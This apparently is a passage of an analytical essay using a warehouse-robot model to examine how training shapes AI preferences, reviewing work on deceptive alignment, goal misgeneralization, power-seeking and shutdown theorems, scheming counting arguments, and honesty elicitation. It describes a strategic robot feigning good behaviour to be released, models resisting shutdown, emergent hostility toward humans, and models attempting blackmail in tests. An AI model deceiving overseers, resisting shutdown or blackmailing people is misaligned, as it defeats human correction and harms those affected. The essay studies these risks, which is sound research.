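On its first trip to shelf A, the robot predicts a reward of 0 and receives 1, so both weights go up to 0.2. Its estimate for the yard is now 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, although it has never entered the yard. Later trips will change the estimate again, but no one will ever check whether it is right.

By contrast, the rule never changes the weight on harm to visitors, because harm is 0 throughout training. If that weight started at a random value of 0.3, the trained robot would have a mild preference for harming visitors, and if it started at −0.3, the robot would have a mild aversion to it.

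Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the agent's behaviour. Strictly speaking, then, training does not work only through behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.9999. A weight that nothing else affects falls to 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps, and to less than 0.005% after 100,000. Weight decay would therefore remove the robot's leftover preference for harm, but it would also remove a leftover aversion to harm, and a robot indifferent to harm would drive into the visitor in front of shelf A.

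Weight decay removes only what the network doesn't use for something else. If the robot's attitude to the yard comes from its weights on parcels and noise, the rewards for driving to A keep those weights in place. So decay makes a separate fondness for the yard less likely, but does little to prevent a fondness that comes from the robot's liking for parcels.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a related argument about long-term goals. If an AI doesn't need them to do well in training, they look like redundant circuitry and might compete with the pursuit of immediate reward, so training should push against them. This is plausible when a preference affects what the AI does. But a preference for the yard doesn't compete with anything while the door is shut, so there is no training pressure to strengthen or weaken it.

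### Training on text and answers

Language models learn to predict human-written text before anyone scores them for being helpful. This text covers much more of the world than a model can influence, including wars, distant planets and the next century, along with what people think about them. To predict it well, the model has to represent opinions about many things it cannot influence.

It is harder to say whether this gives the model preferences. A good predictor can continue a speech in favour of a war as well as a speech against it, so the text supplies attitudes without determining which ones the model will act on. Later training and the prompt may determine that, but they build on what the model learned from the text, whereas the warehouse robot's training starts from nothing. If a model has learned to act like a considerate person in ordinary conversations, it may draw on what the text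 implies about how considerate people behave in other situations.

Trainers can also ask the model directly about states it can't influence. A language model that can't open a dam can still answer "Should you open the dam?", and trainers can reward it for answering "no". This feedback directly trains the model's answers, but it changes the model's preferences only to the extent that the same parts of the network produce both.

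Suppose we give the warehouse robot a loudspeaker and ask whether it would drive into the yard if the door were open. A robot with R₁₀₀ at first says yes, because it consults its route planner. We score that answer −1 and the answer "no" +1. Training could lower the value the planner gives to the yard, which is what we want. It could also leave the planner alone and teach the robot to say "no" whenever it hears the word "yard". Either change makes the robot answer "no" every time, so both earn the same reward.

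Even plenty of feedback on a subject can leave a model's preferences about it unsettled. Suppose trainers penalise a model whenever they catch it making a misleading statement. The model might come to dislike misleading people, or to dislike getting caught. It might also avoid getting caught only because that would spoil some other plan. If the trainers catch every misleading statement, a model with any of these motives does best by being honest. The motives lead to different behaviour when the model can mislead somebody without anyone noticing, which never happened in training.

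If the trainers sometimes miss a misleading statement and score it well because it sounds better than the truth, training does distinguish between these motives, and it favours the model that minds only getting caught. Cotra's scenario depends on such errors, since Alex's human raters have predictable biases that reward some dishonest answers. Better raters would help in that scenario, but not with a model whose misleading statements they already catch every time, because they would find nothing new to correct.

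### Outcomes after the episode ends

An AI may also care about what happens after its training episode ends. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* reports that several writers expect this, including Joe Carlsmith, who has described an argument that most goals don't come with time limits by default. Training may still influence a preference about later outcomes, even though nothing that happens after an episode contributes to its score, because the preference can affect what the agent does during the episode.

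Suppose a robot cares about reaching the yard at any time, including after training, and knows that a lever at corner C will unlock the yard once training is finished. After discounting for the wait, the yard is worth 30 to it. The robot drives to C and pulls the lever, because 30 is more than the 1 it would get from A. The trainers see the detour and give it a score of 0, so training makes the detour less likely. Training may weaken the robot's preference for the yard, its concern for what happens later, or its tendency to connect the lever with the yard. This case fits the essay's claim that long-term goals compete with immediate reward.

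Without the lever, nothing the robot does affects whether the door will ever open. The prospect of the yard then cancels out, as the bonus for the lamp did, so the robot drives to A.

Now suppose the robot also knows that the trainers will release it into an open warehouse if it drives to A reliably and scrap it if it doesn't. Its preference for the yard becomes a reason to drive to A. Each drive to A earns a reward, so training reinforces the behaviour that the preference produces.

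The preference is the same in all these cases, but training's effect on it depends on what the robot believes it can influence, as with the switch for the lamp. Training works against the preference when the robot can pursue it at the expense of its score, has no effect when the robot can't pursue it at all, and may strengthen it when scoring well is the way to satisfy it.

This also limits what we can infer from a robot that leaves the lever alone. If it knows what the lever does and expects no other consequences, the yard must be worth less to it than the drive to A. But if it expects the trainers to scrap any robot that touches the lever, it may value the yard very highly and be waiting for its release.

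### Three robots that end up in the yard

Suppose the yard is closer to the dock than A is, and a robot in the yard would do serious damage. Three robots drive to A in every training episode, and all three enter the yard when somebody opens the door after training.

| Robot | What it values | Why it drives to A in training |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic robot | the yard | the trainers release robots that do |
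| Nearest-place robot | whichever place is nearest | A is the nearest place it can enter |
| Robot with R₁₀₀ | the yard at 100, A at 1 | A is the best place it can reach |

The strategic robot is an example of what Evan Hubinger calls deceptive alignment, which *Two Tales of AI Takeover* defines as behaving well in the short term purely as a means to some long-term goal that the AI's designers don't share. The robot places no value on A. If it believes that driving there gives it a probability p of being let into the yard later, the drive is worth 100p to it before any discount for the wait, and the other route is worth 0, so even a tiny p is enough to make it prefer the drive to A. But the robot needs to understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and recognise when it is safe to stop pretending. The essay casts doubt on whether training would produce all this,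 since a robot that simply did as it was told could score just as well without it.

The nearest-place robot resembles the mouse that learned to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. It has no hidden plan, and its goal of reaching the nearest place guided every drive it made. Because A was always nearest, the trainers rewarded the robot for pursuing that goal in every episode. They could have exposed the goal by building a closer shelf with a score of 0.

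The robot with R₁₀₀ goes to A because it values being there, as its trainers intended. It would still go to A if another shelf were closer. Its preference for the yard never affected where it drove, and it never held back from something it could have done. It need not know that trainers, training or a later release exist. It deceives nobody, so an investigator who looked for signs of deception in its network would find none.

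This robot's decision-making is also much simpler than the strategic robot's. It compares the places it can reach and drives to the best one, and when the door opens it does the same with one more place to choose from. The doubts in *Two Tales of AI Takeover* about complicated long-term scheming therefore apply less to it. We would still have to explain why it values the yard so highly, but a liking for parcels could be enough if the yard held a hundred times as many as shelf A.

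If the trainers opened the door during training and gave a score of −1,000 for entering the yard, the robot with R₁₀₀ and the nearest-place robot would both drive in and receive the penalty, and training could then correct their behaviour. The strategic robot would drive past the open door and on to A if it recognised the episode as part of its training. Opening a warehouse door is also a low-risk experiment. Giving an AI real control over a power grid to find out what it prefers to do with one would be much riskier.

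If the robot with R₁₀₀ learns that the trainers open the door for robots that drive well, it gains a reason to protect its chance of reaching the yard. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts a weak form of this idea, that an agent has some reason to keep a preference because keeping it makes the preferred outcome more likely. The robot's driving would stay the same, since it was already going to A, but it would have a motive to lie if somebody asked it about the yard.

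## Whether all preferences compatible with training are equally likely

A robot that drives to shelf A in every training episode might have R₀, R₁₀₀ or countless other reward functions. To predict what it will do once the door opens, we need to know how probable each one is. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that these reward functions are all equally probable and concludes that a trained agent in a new situation will probably avoid shutting down.

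### Counting by swapping rewards

Their method comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, but we don't know which value belongs to which outcome. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible arrangements, and one of the fruits has it in the other four, so Pac-Man goes right in two thirds of them. We don't have to assume that he likes fruit or dislikes dying, because the result depends only on there being more outcomes on the right.

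Turner and Tadepalli call the set of all rearrangements of a list of values its orbit. Suppose we can rearrange any list that favours death into n lists that favour survival, and we never get the same list twice. Then lists that favour survival outnumber lists that favour death by at least n to 1 in every orbit. For Pac-Man, n is 2, because we can swap the value of death with that of the cherry or that of the apple. The agent doesn't have to be a perfect optimiser for the theorem to apply, but its choice does have to respond to the swaps, which rules out a "stubborn" agent that makes the same choice whatever its values are.

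Krakovna and Kramar apply this count to trained agents. They start from the training-compatible set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is best in each state visited during training. For the warehouse robot, this set includes R₀ and R₁₀₀.

They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down. Suppose that after training, the owner carries our robot to another site and switches it on in a hall, N. One action shuts the robot down by taking it to an off state, T, which it can never leave. Three other actions lead to loading bays, X₁, X₂ and X₃, where the robot can stay as long as it likes. It collects the reward for T only once, but it collects the reward for a bay on every move it spends there. With a discount of 0.9, staying in a bay forever is worth

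1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

times the bay's reward.

The table starts with a reward function that favours shutdown and then swaps the value of T with the value of each bay.

| Swap | T | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Return from shutdown | Best return from a bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| T and X₁ | 5 | 60 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 600 |
| T and X₂ | 3 | 5 | 60 | 1 | 3 | 600 |
| T and X₃ | 1 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 1 | 600 |

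Krakovna and Kramar prove that every such swap has this effect. They call a state recurrent if some policy is certain to keep returning to it. For a recurrent state X, let V be the number of visits the agent can expect under such a policy, with later visits discounted:

V = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ 𝟙(sₜ = X) ], with t running from 1 to infinity.

𝟙 is 1 when the agent is in X and 0 otherwise. The bays have V = 10. The proof takes three steps for any recurrent state with V above 1.

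1. If shutdown is the best choice, r(T) must be at least V × r(X), because otherwise the agent would do better by going to X and returning there.
2. Since V is above 1, r(T) is greater than r(X), leaving ties aside.
3. After the swap, going to X returns at least V × r(T), while shutdown returns only r(X). The agent therefore no longer shuts down.

The swaps also never produce the same list twice. T's old value is the largest of those involved, so we can find the bay that now has it, undo the swap and recover the original list. With n recurrent states, each list that favours shutdown therefore has n partners of its own that don't. So at least n/(n + 1) of the lists avoid shutdown, which is 75% for three bays and 99% for 99 bays.

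These figures are minimums. If the four values are 10, 9, 8 and 7, all 24 arrangements favour a bay, because T would have to be worth at least ten times as much as the best bay to compete. If we draw the four values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that the robot shuts down is

∫₀¹ (t/10)³ dt = 1/4,000.

The discount determines how many states count towards n. A bay that takes k moves to reach has V = 10 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, which is above 1 only if the bay is at most 22 moves away. With a discount of 0.99, the limit is 459 moves. So an agent that cares more about the distant future has more reasons to stay on.

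### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training, which they represent as a reward function.
- Training selects this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount is close enough to 1.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

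Adding a constant to every reward to satisfy the fourth assumption can change the robot's choice. Adding 10, for example, raises the return from shutdown by 10 and the return from staying in a bay by 100. The swaps may also fail if rewards can be negative. Suppose T is worth −5 and the bays are worth −1, −2 and −3. Staying in the best bay returns −10, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the values of T and X₁, shutdown returns −1 and the best bay returns −20, so the robot still shuts down. It has no reason to prolong its stay when every reward at the new site is negative.

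We need to state the second assumption more exactly, because there is no uniform distribution over all non-negative numbers. We could set an upper limit on rewards and round them, as Thorstad (2026) suggests in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. But the proof needs only the weaker assumption that swapping the values of T and a bay never changes the probability of a reward function.

### Roads that the robot turned down

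The proof also requires that the swapped reward functions still fit the agent's behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar argue that they do, because rearranging the rewards of states the agent didn't visit in training doesn't change the rewards it received there. We can test this step on the original warehouse.

The trained robot visits D and A, but not B, C or Y. R₁₀₀ is in the set and assigns 100 to Y and 0 to C. If those two values are swapped, the route through B to C returns 0.9 × 100 = 90, which exceeds the 1 for driving to A. A robot with these preferences would have driven to the corner, so the swapped reward function is not in the set.

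The robot received the same rewards in training under both functions, but whether its behaviour was optimal also depends on what it could have received on the routes it didn't take. Under Krakovna and Kramar's definition, the optimal action is the one with the highest "expected reward". The problem remains even if we count only the reward for the next move, because we could then swap Y with B instead, and driving to B would beat driving to A by 100 to 1.

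Their sixth assumption allows such cases, because it rules out travel from the new situation to the training states but not travel in the other direction. Suppose a one-way road had always led from the dock to the hall at the new site, and the robot had never taken it. Let A be worth 1 and the hall 0, and suppose T and the three bays can each be worth only 0 or 0.5.

- Taking the road and shutting down would return 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at most. This is less than 1, so T can have either value.
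- Taking the road and staying in a bay worth 0.5 would return 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.5. The robot would have done this instead of driving to A, so every bay must be worth 0.

Only two reward functions fit the robot's training. One makes it indifferent between shutting down and staying on, and the other makes it shut down. This example satisfies all six assumptions, so the theorem predicts that at least 75% of the compatible reward functions that give the robot a preference would make it prefer a bay, but neither does.

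Even when rewards can vary continuously, the road makes a large difference. The robot's refusal to take it shows that T is worth less than about 1.11 and each bay less than about 0.11. The limit for a bay is low because the robot could collect rewards there forever, so even a small reward would have led it to take the road in training. If we draw values uniformly within these limits, the robot shuts down with probability 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 4,000 for the uniform draws without the road.

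We can repair the theorem by assuming that the agent could not have reached T or the recurrent states from any state it visited in training. The swaps then leave every policy's training return unchanged, so the proof works. Our robot satisfies this condition if there was no road and the owner carried it to the new site. The repaired theorem covers only states the agent could not have reached, rather than every state it did not visit. Thorstad's restatement, in which rewards in unvisited states are fully unconstrained, needs the same correction.

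### Preferences that extend to new situations

Thorstad's main objection is to the assumption of equal probability. He asks us to imagine coming across an unattended pet albino snake. We could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but most of us would just walk away, even if we had never seen an albino snake, because we have learned from other situations not to steal or be cruel. Under the assumption of equal probability, an artificial agent would walk away with a probability of at most one half, and that probability would fall quickly as we thought of more things it could do with the snake.

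He argues that current AI systems don't work like this. They learn to represent features such as snakes, theft and the sale of pets, and apply what they have learned about these features to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal albino snakes either. He claims only that systems' behaviour in unfamiliar situations is far from a random draw, not that it is always good.

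The warehouse robot that values places for their parcels illustrates the objection. If one bay at the new site is full of parcels and another is empty, the robot will value the full one more. Swapping the two values gives a reward function that fits the robot's training equally well. The proof treats the two functions as equally likely, but a robot that learns about parcels would never acquire the swapped one.

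Thorstad suggests that an agent could similarly learn to honour shutdown requests from its experience of other requests. This is plausible, but the agent might generalise in a way its trainers did not intend. Suppose our robot values obeying an order at v. In training, an operator sometimes told it to wait, and it always gave up a delivery worth 1 to obey, so v is above 1. At the new site, the robot can earn 0.5 per move in a bay, so staying there forever is worth 5. When the operator tells it to shut down, obeying earns it v once. The robot therefore shuts down if v is 6 but keeps working if v is 2.

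Both robots have learned about obedience from other orders, as Thorstad expects, and both have perfect training records. Because they learned from features, they behaved systematically at the new site, but the training reward did not guarantee that a robot would value obedience enough. Thorstad grants that it might be wise to give agents plenty of experience with shutdown requests during training.

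He also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt also gave this instruction priority over all others. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the researchers explained how to comply.

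We would not expect a sentence of instructions to change the models' behaviour so consistently if their attitudes to shutdown had been random draws. They were evidently applying what they had learned about following instructions. But most of them did not need to prefer staying on in order to resist shutdown, since they had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. As Thorstad points out, the experiment involved a single harmless task, so we can learn little from it about what models would do if more were at stake.

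### What counting can establish

Similar arguments appear in a wider debate about whether AI systems will behave well in training only to gain power later, as our strategic robot did. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such systems schemers. He explains that few goals would directly motivate a model to behave well in training, but a model with almost any long-term goal might behave well to pursue that goal later. On what he calls the strict counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

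Carlsmith doubts this inference because training doesn't choose between models at random. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ goals that make a model a schemer for every goal that doesn't. If each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome these odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which says that the possibility of scheming should be taken seriously because there are so many different ways to become a schemer. After considering other arguments too, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

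In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions and put the probability at 0.1% or less. They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should fail on any problem they hadn't seen in training. For example, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers. A rule chosen at random from all those that give the right answers to the 992 problems would get only about 5,000 of the other problems right, but networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen before.

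A network can do well on its training data and still fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks got almost every training example right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though there were bad networks close to it.

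In the discussion below the essay, one reader replied that the argument should have counted settings of a network's weights instead of rules. Many settings can implement the same simple rule, so simple rules such as addition can account for more settings than complex ones. Counting could then be compatible with successful generalisation, but we could no longer treat each goal as equally likely, and we would need to know which goals are simple for a particular network. Another reader added that the simplest goal need not be the one we want.

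The choice of what to count can change the resulting probability. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

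The same problem arises with the locked yard. Suppose we want to know how likely the robot is to value the yard more than shelf A, which is worth 1. If every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, the probability is 99%. If the yard's value is between 0.01 and 100 and each tenfold range within those limits is equally likely, the probability is 50%. Nothing in the training record favours one of these distributions over the other.

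Belrose and Pope also argue that we should not treat goals as precise things inside an AI that training has to get right. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. If almost every dot in the frog's surroundings is a fly, evolution favors both aims about equally. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to face.

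This is a good answer if the situations stay the same. But if somebody starts throwing black pellets at the frog, we need to know whether it will snap at them, whatever we think its real aim is. Likewise, we need to know what the robot will do when the door opens.

### Which explanation a learner adopts

If several solutions fit the data, which one the learner finds depends on its inductive bias. For example, a simple learner might have to find a coin that is always at the end of a video game level. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and the end together, and it estimates rewards from two features, one for each. The end is easier to detect, so its feature has a strength of 2, while the coin's has a strength of 1.

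Both weights start at 0, and each update changes them in proportion to the strength of their features. The weight for the end therefore stays twice as large as the weight for the coin. Learning stops when the estimate reaches 1:

2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.

The learner now estimates the value of the end without a coin at 0.8 and of a coin elsewhere at 0.2, so it goes to the end if we separate the two. A weight of 0 on the end and 1 on the coin would have fitted the training data equally well, but would have sent the learner to the coin. It ended up with the other solution because of how it updates its weights and how strongly it detects each feature.

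If we move the coin in some of the training levels, the learner finds that the coin alone is worth 1 and the end alone is worth 0, so those are the only weights that fit. In this simple case, moving the coin in any share of the levels is enough in the long run, although learning takes longer if the share is small.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment with neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents avoided the obstacles competently, but they often missed the coin and went to the end of the level.

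*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, gives figures for a similar agent. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then played 50,000 levels with the coin in random places and got it in 59.13% of them. An agent that only runs to the right will collect many coins by accident, so this doesn't mean that the trained agent was looking for the coin in most levels. It did 3.63 percentage points better than the paper's baseline, perhaps only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

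Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. The more often they moved it, the less often the agents ran past it in the tests. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original result and then varied the coin's position in another way, placing it at random within the last 20% of each training level. The resulting agent also collected coins in the other 80%, where it had never seen one.

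If training selected at random from all the reward functions compatible with it, none of these agents would have behaved so consistently. Some of those functions might favour a particular platform or a patch of sky, and very few would favour the coin in every new position. The results support Thorstad's claim that agents generalise from features. But the original agents generalised from the wrong feature, even though their trainers had rewarded them correctly in every level.

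A small change to the training levels corrected this by separating two features that had always occurred together. That remedy is unavailable if the robot values the yard for a feature that no reachable place has.

More data without rewards can also help. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, although it received no information about rewards there. Unlike the standard agent, it learned to pursue the coin. Its learning method was designed to use the evidence in these levels that the coin was not always at the end. A robot that had never seen the yard would have no such evidence to learn from.

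### Attitudes that language models pick up

Language models can express preferences about things they can't influence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as world events and gains or losses of money and lives. They fitted a score to each outcome, much as Brown and Young did for the coloured objects in their mazes. Larger models chose more consistently, and a single set of scores described their choices better. No developer would have wanted some of the resulting rankings. For example, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o valued people's lives differently depending on their country.

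These results suggest that training can leave a model with orderly preferences that nobody aimed for. But the researchers made the models choose between two outcomes, even when they had no real preference. If a model with no preference names the first outcome 90% of the time, it will choose a given outcome in 90% of trials when that outcome comes first and 10% when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, which correctly suggests indifference but hides how much the answer depends on the order. Slight preferences are harder to interpret. If a model chooses one outcome 55% of the time in both orders, it may care slightly more about that outcome, or it may have seen similar sentences more often. The scores also describe only what a model says it would choose, which may not match what it would do, as with the robot's loudspeaker.

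Training on one subject can change a model's attitudes to other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

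The examples did not mention humans and AIs, so they neither rewarded nor penalised any opinion about them. A model could have fitted the examples just as well by learning to write bad code and changing nothing else. In a comparison, Betley and colleagues used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, and that model did not become hostile. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who secretly harm others in one way tend to be malicious in other ways too.

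## What behavioural tests can and cannot reveal

Training on flawed code changed what GPT-4o wrote about humans and AIs, so developers can't work out a model's preferences from the subjects they trained it on. They have to test the finished model. The value of a purely behavioural test depends on how closely it resembles the situation the developers care about, and on whether the model can tell the two apart.

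### Predicting an AI whose goal is known

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an observer can predict an AI's choices in an environment where nobody has seen it act. The AI has a world model, which contains its beliefs about what each action would lead to, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer sees the AI's situations, its actions and the resulting utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The AI is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions in training are correct.

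The observer therefore knows what the AI wants, but is still uncertain what the AI thinks would happen if somebody changed the environment. This is because models of the world that make the same predictions about training can differ in what they predict about the change.

After such a change, the AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action because no model of the world that fits the data makes it the best choice. The AI is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action but one. To rule out an action d*, the observer looks for another action d that beats it under every such model. Bellot and colleagues call the AI's expected utility for d minus its expected utility for d* the preference gap. If the smallest gap across these models is above 0, the AI will not choose d*.

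Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for a change that fixes a variable Z at the value z. In situation c, the observer can rule out d* if and only if some other action d satisfies L(d) > H(d*), where

L(d) = E[Y | c, z; d] P(c, z; d) / ( P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d) )

H(d*) = ( E[Y | c, z; d*] P(c, z; d*) + 1 − P(z; d*) ) / ( P(c, z; d*) + 1 − P(z; d*) ).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E[Y \| c, z; d] | the average utility in training when the AI took action d, the situation was c and Z happened to be z |
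| P(c, z; d) | how often c and z occurred together in training under action d |
| 1 − P(z; d) | how often Z had some other value |

The last term measures what training leaves open. It covers the cases where Z was not z, so the data don't show what would have happened in them if Z had been z. L(d) is the lowest utility the AI might expect from d, which it would expect if it thought all those cases would turn into cases of c with a utility of 0. H(d*) is the highest utility it might expect from d*, which it would expect if it thought the same cases would yield a utility of 1.

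### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient ends up healthy and 0 otherwise. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, z. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at z.

| Patients in training | Share | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
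|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure z | 40% | half | all |
| Other blood pressure | 60% | a third | a third |

The AI uses no other information about the patient, so c drops out and both denominators equal 1. For the 40% who have blood pressure z anyway, the drug changes nothing. Treatment 1 makes all of them healthy and treatment 0 makes half of them healthy, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 over the whole population.

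For the other 60%, the AI might believe that the drug makes treatment 1 work for everybody and treatment 0 for nobody, or the reverse. Treatment 1's lead could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The guaranteed preference gap is −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

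Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the training data perfectly but lead to opposite choices. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

The observer could learn more from a different mix of training patients, but not from more patients of the same kind. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had blood pressure z. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow the range, as it does for reward functions. But if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out anything, whatever the training data show.

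In the warehouse, the door is never open during training. The theorem assumes that every combination of values sometimes occurs, so it doesn't strictly cover this case, but as the share of training episodes with an open door approaches 0, the guaranteed gap approaches −1, its lowest possible value. Even an observer who knew exactly what a robot wanted could not then predict its choice from its training behaviour, because the robot might believe anything about what lies behind the door.

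With R₀ and R₁₀₀, we had the opposite problem, because we knew what the robot believed about the door but not how it valued the yard. With a real AI, we may know neither. Bellot and colleagues show how the guarantees weaken as the observer assumes less.

| What the observer assumes | Guaranteed gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Guaranteed gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about training are correct, and it pursues recorded health | −0.4 | −0.8 |
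| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which includes at least 90% of the patients recorded as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues something with no known link to recorded health | −1 | −1 |

The third row is only slightly worse than the first because the observer knows how the AI's own idea of health relates to the recorded one among training patients with blood pressure z. The warehouse robot's trainers have no such information about the yard.

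### Perfect feedback can still produce a dishonest AI

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about training. They want an AI that answers questions honestly, even when its developers can't check the answers. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, so an honest AI can be wrong.

A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training condition, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Some training methods may produce any agent whose behaviour in training is optimal. According to one lemma, such a method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal after training if the environment is ambiguous and, in some other condition, the best policies for one goal do very badly by the other.

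The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal in every condition, inside and outside training.
2. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent's training behaviour is also optimal for the right goal.
3. The agent is therefore one that the method may produce.
4. In the condition where the goals diverge, it does very badly by the right goal.

R₀ and R₁₀₀ are a pair of such goals if the door stays shut throughout training.

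Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty by considering an AI that labels code as correct or faulty, while a human engineer checks the labels. Suppose the engineer judges all 1,000 pieces of code in training correctly. An honest AI gets a perfect score. So does an AI that predicts what the engineer will conclude, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. If both see code after training with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest AI labels it faulty and the simulator labels it correct.

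If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, training favours the simulator over an honest AI. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of flaw, which occurs in 20 of the 1,000 pieces. An honest AI that spots the flaw earns 980 rewards, while the simulator earns 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the engineer makes such mistakes, every agent with optimal training behaviour is a simulator. With perfect feedback, both agents would earn the same reward, so training would not favour either one.

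They summarise their result by saying that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent "with certainty", even if the feedback in training is perfect. The theorem itself also requires the strategy to be indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

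The theorem doesn't give a probability of dishonesty, so it is consistent with a training method whose inductive bias might lead to an honest agent 999 times in 1,000. If a method always produced honest agents and its developers had good reason to believe so, the theorem would not apply, though training scores alone could not give them that reason. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

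### Hidden from the trainers or out of the robot's reach

The AI can find and act on the flaw, which is hidden from the engineer. The robot cannot reach the yard, although the trainers can observe it.

Suppose some of the parcels contain glass, and the trainers never look inside. From the first episode, a careful robot handles these parcels differently than a careless one does, but both get the same score for arriving at the shelf. An observer who saw everything in the warehouse could tell these two robots apart, but could not distinguish R₀ from R₁₀₀.

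Trainers can therefore learn about the glass by opening parcels from past episodes, but they have to open the door to learn about the yard. In both cases, though, robots with different preferences earn the same training score, so the trainers' feedback does not favour the robot they want.

### Simulated opportunities

If opening the real door is too dangerous, the trainers could feed the robot's camera a picture of an open door and see where the robot steers. Researchers do something similar with language models. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, leading models took harmful actions in earlier test scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the misbehaviour in the blackmail tests. Newer models may be less willing to blackmail people, or they may be better at recognising the scenario.

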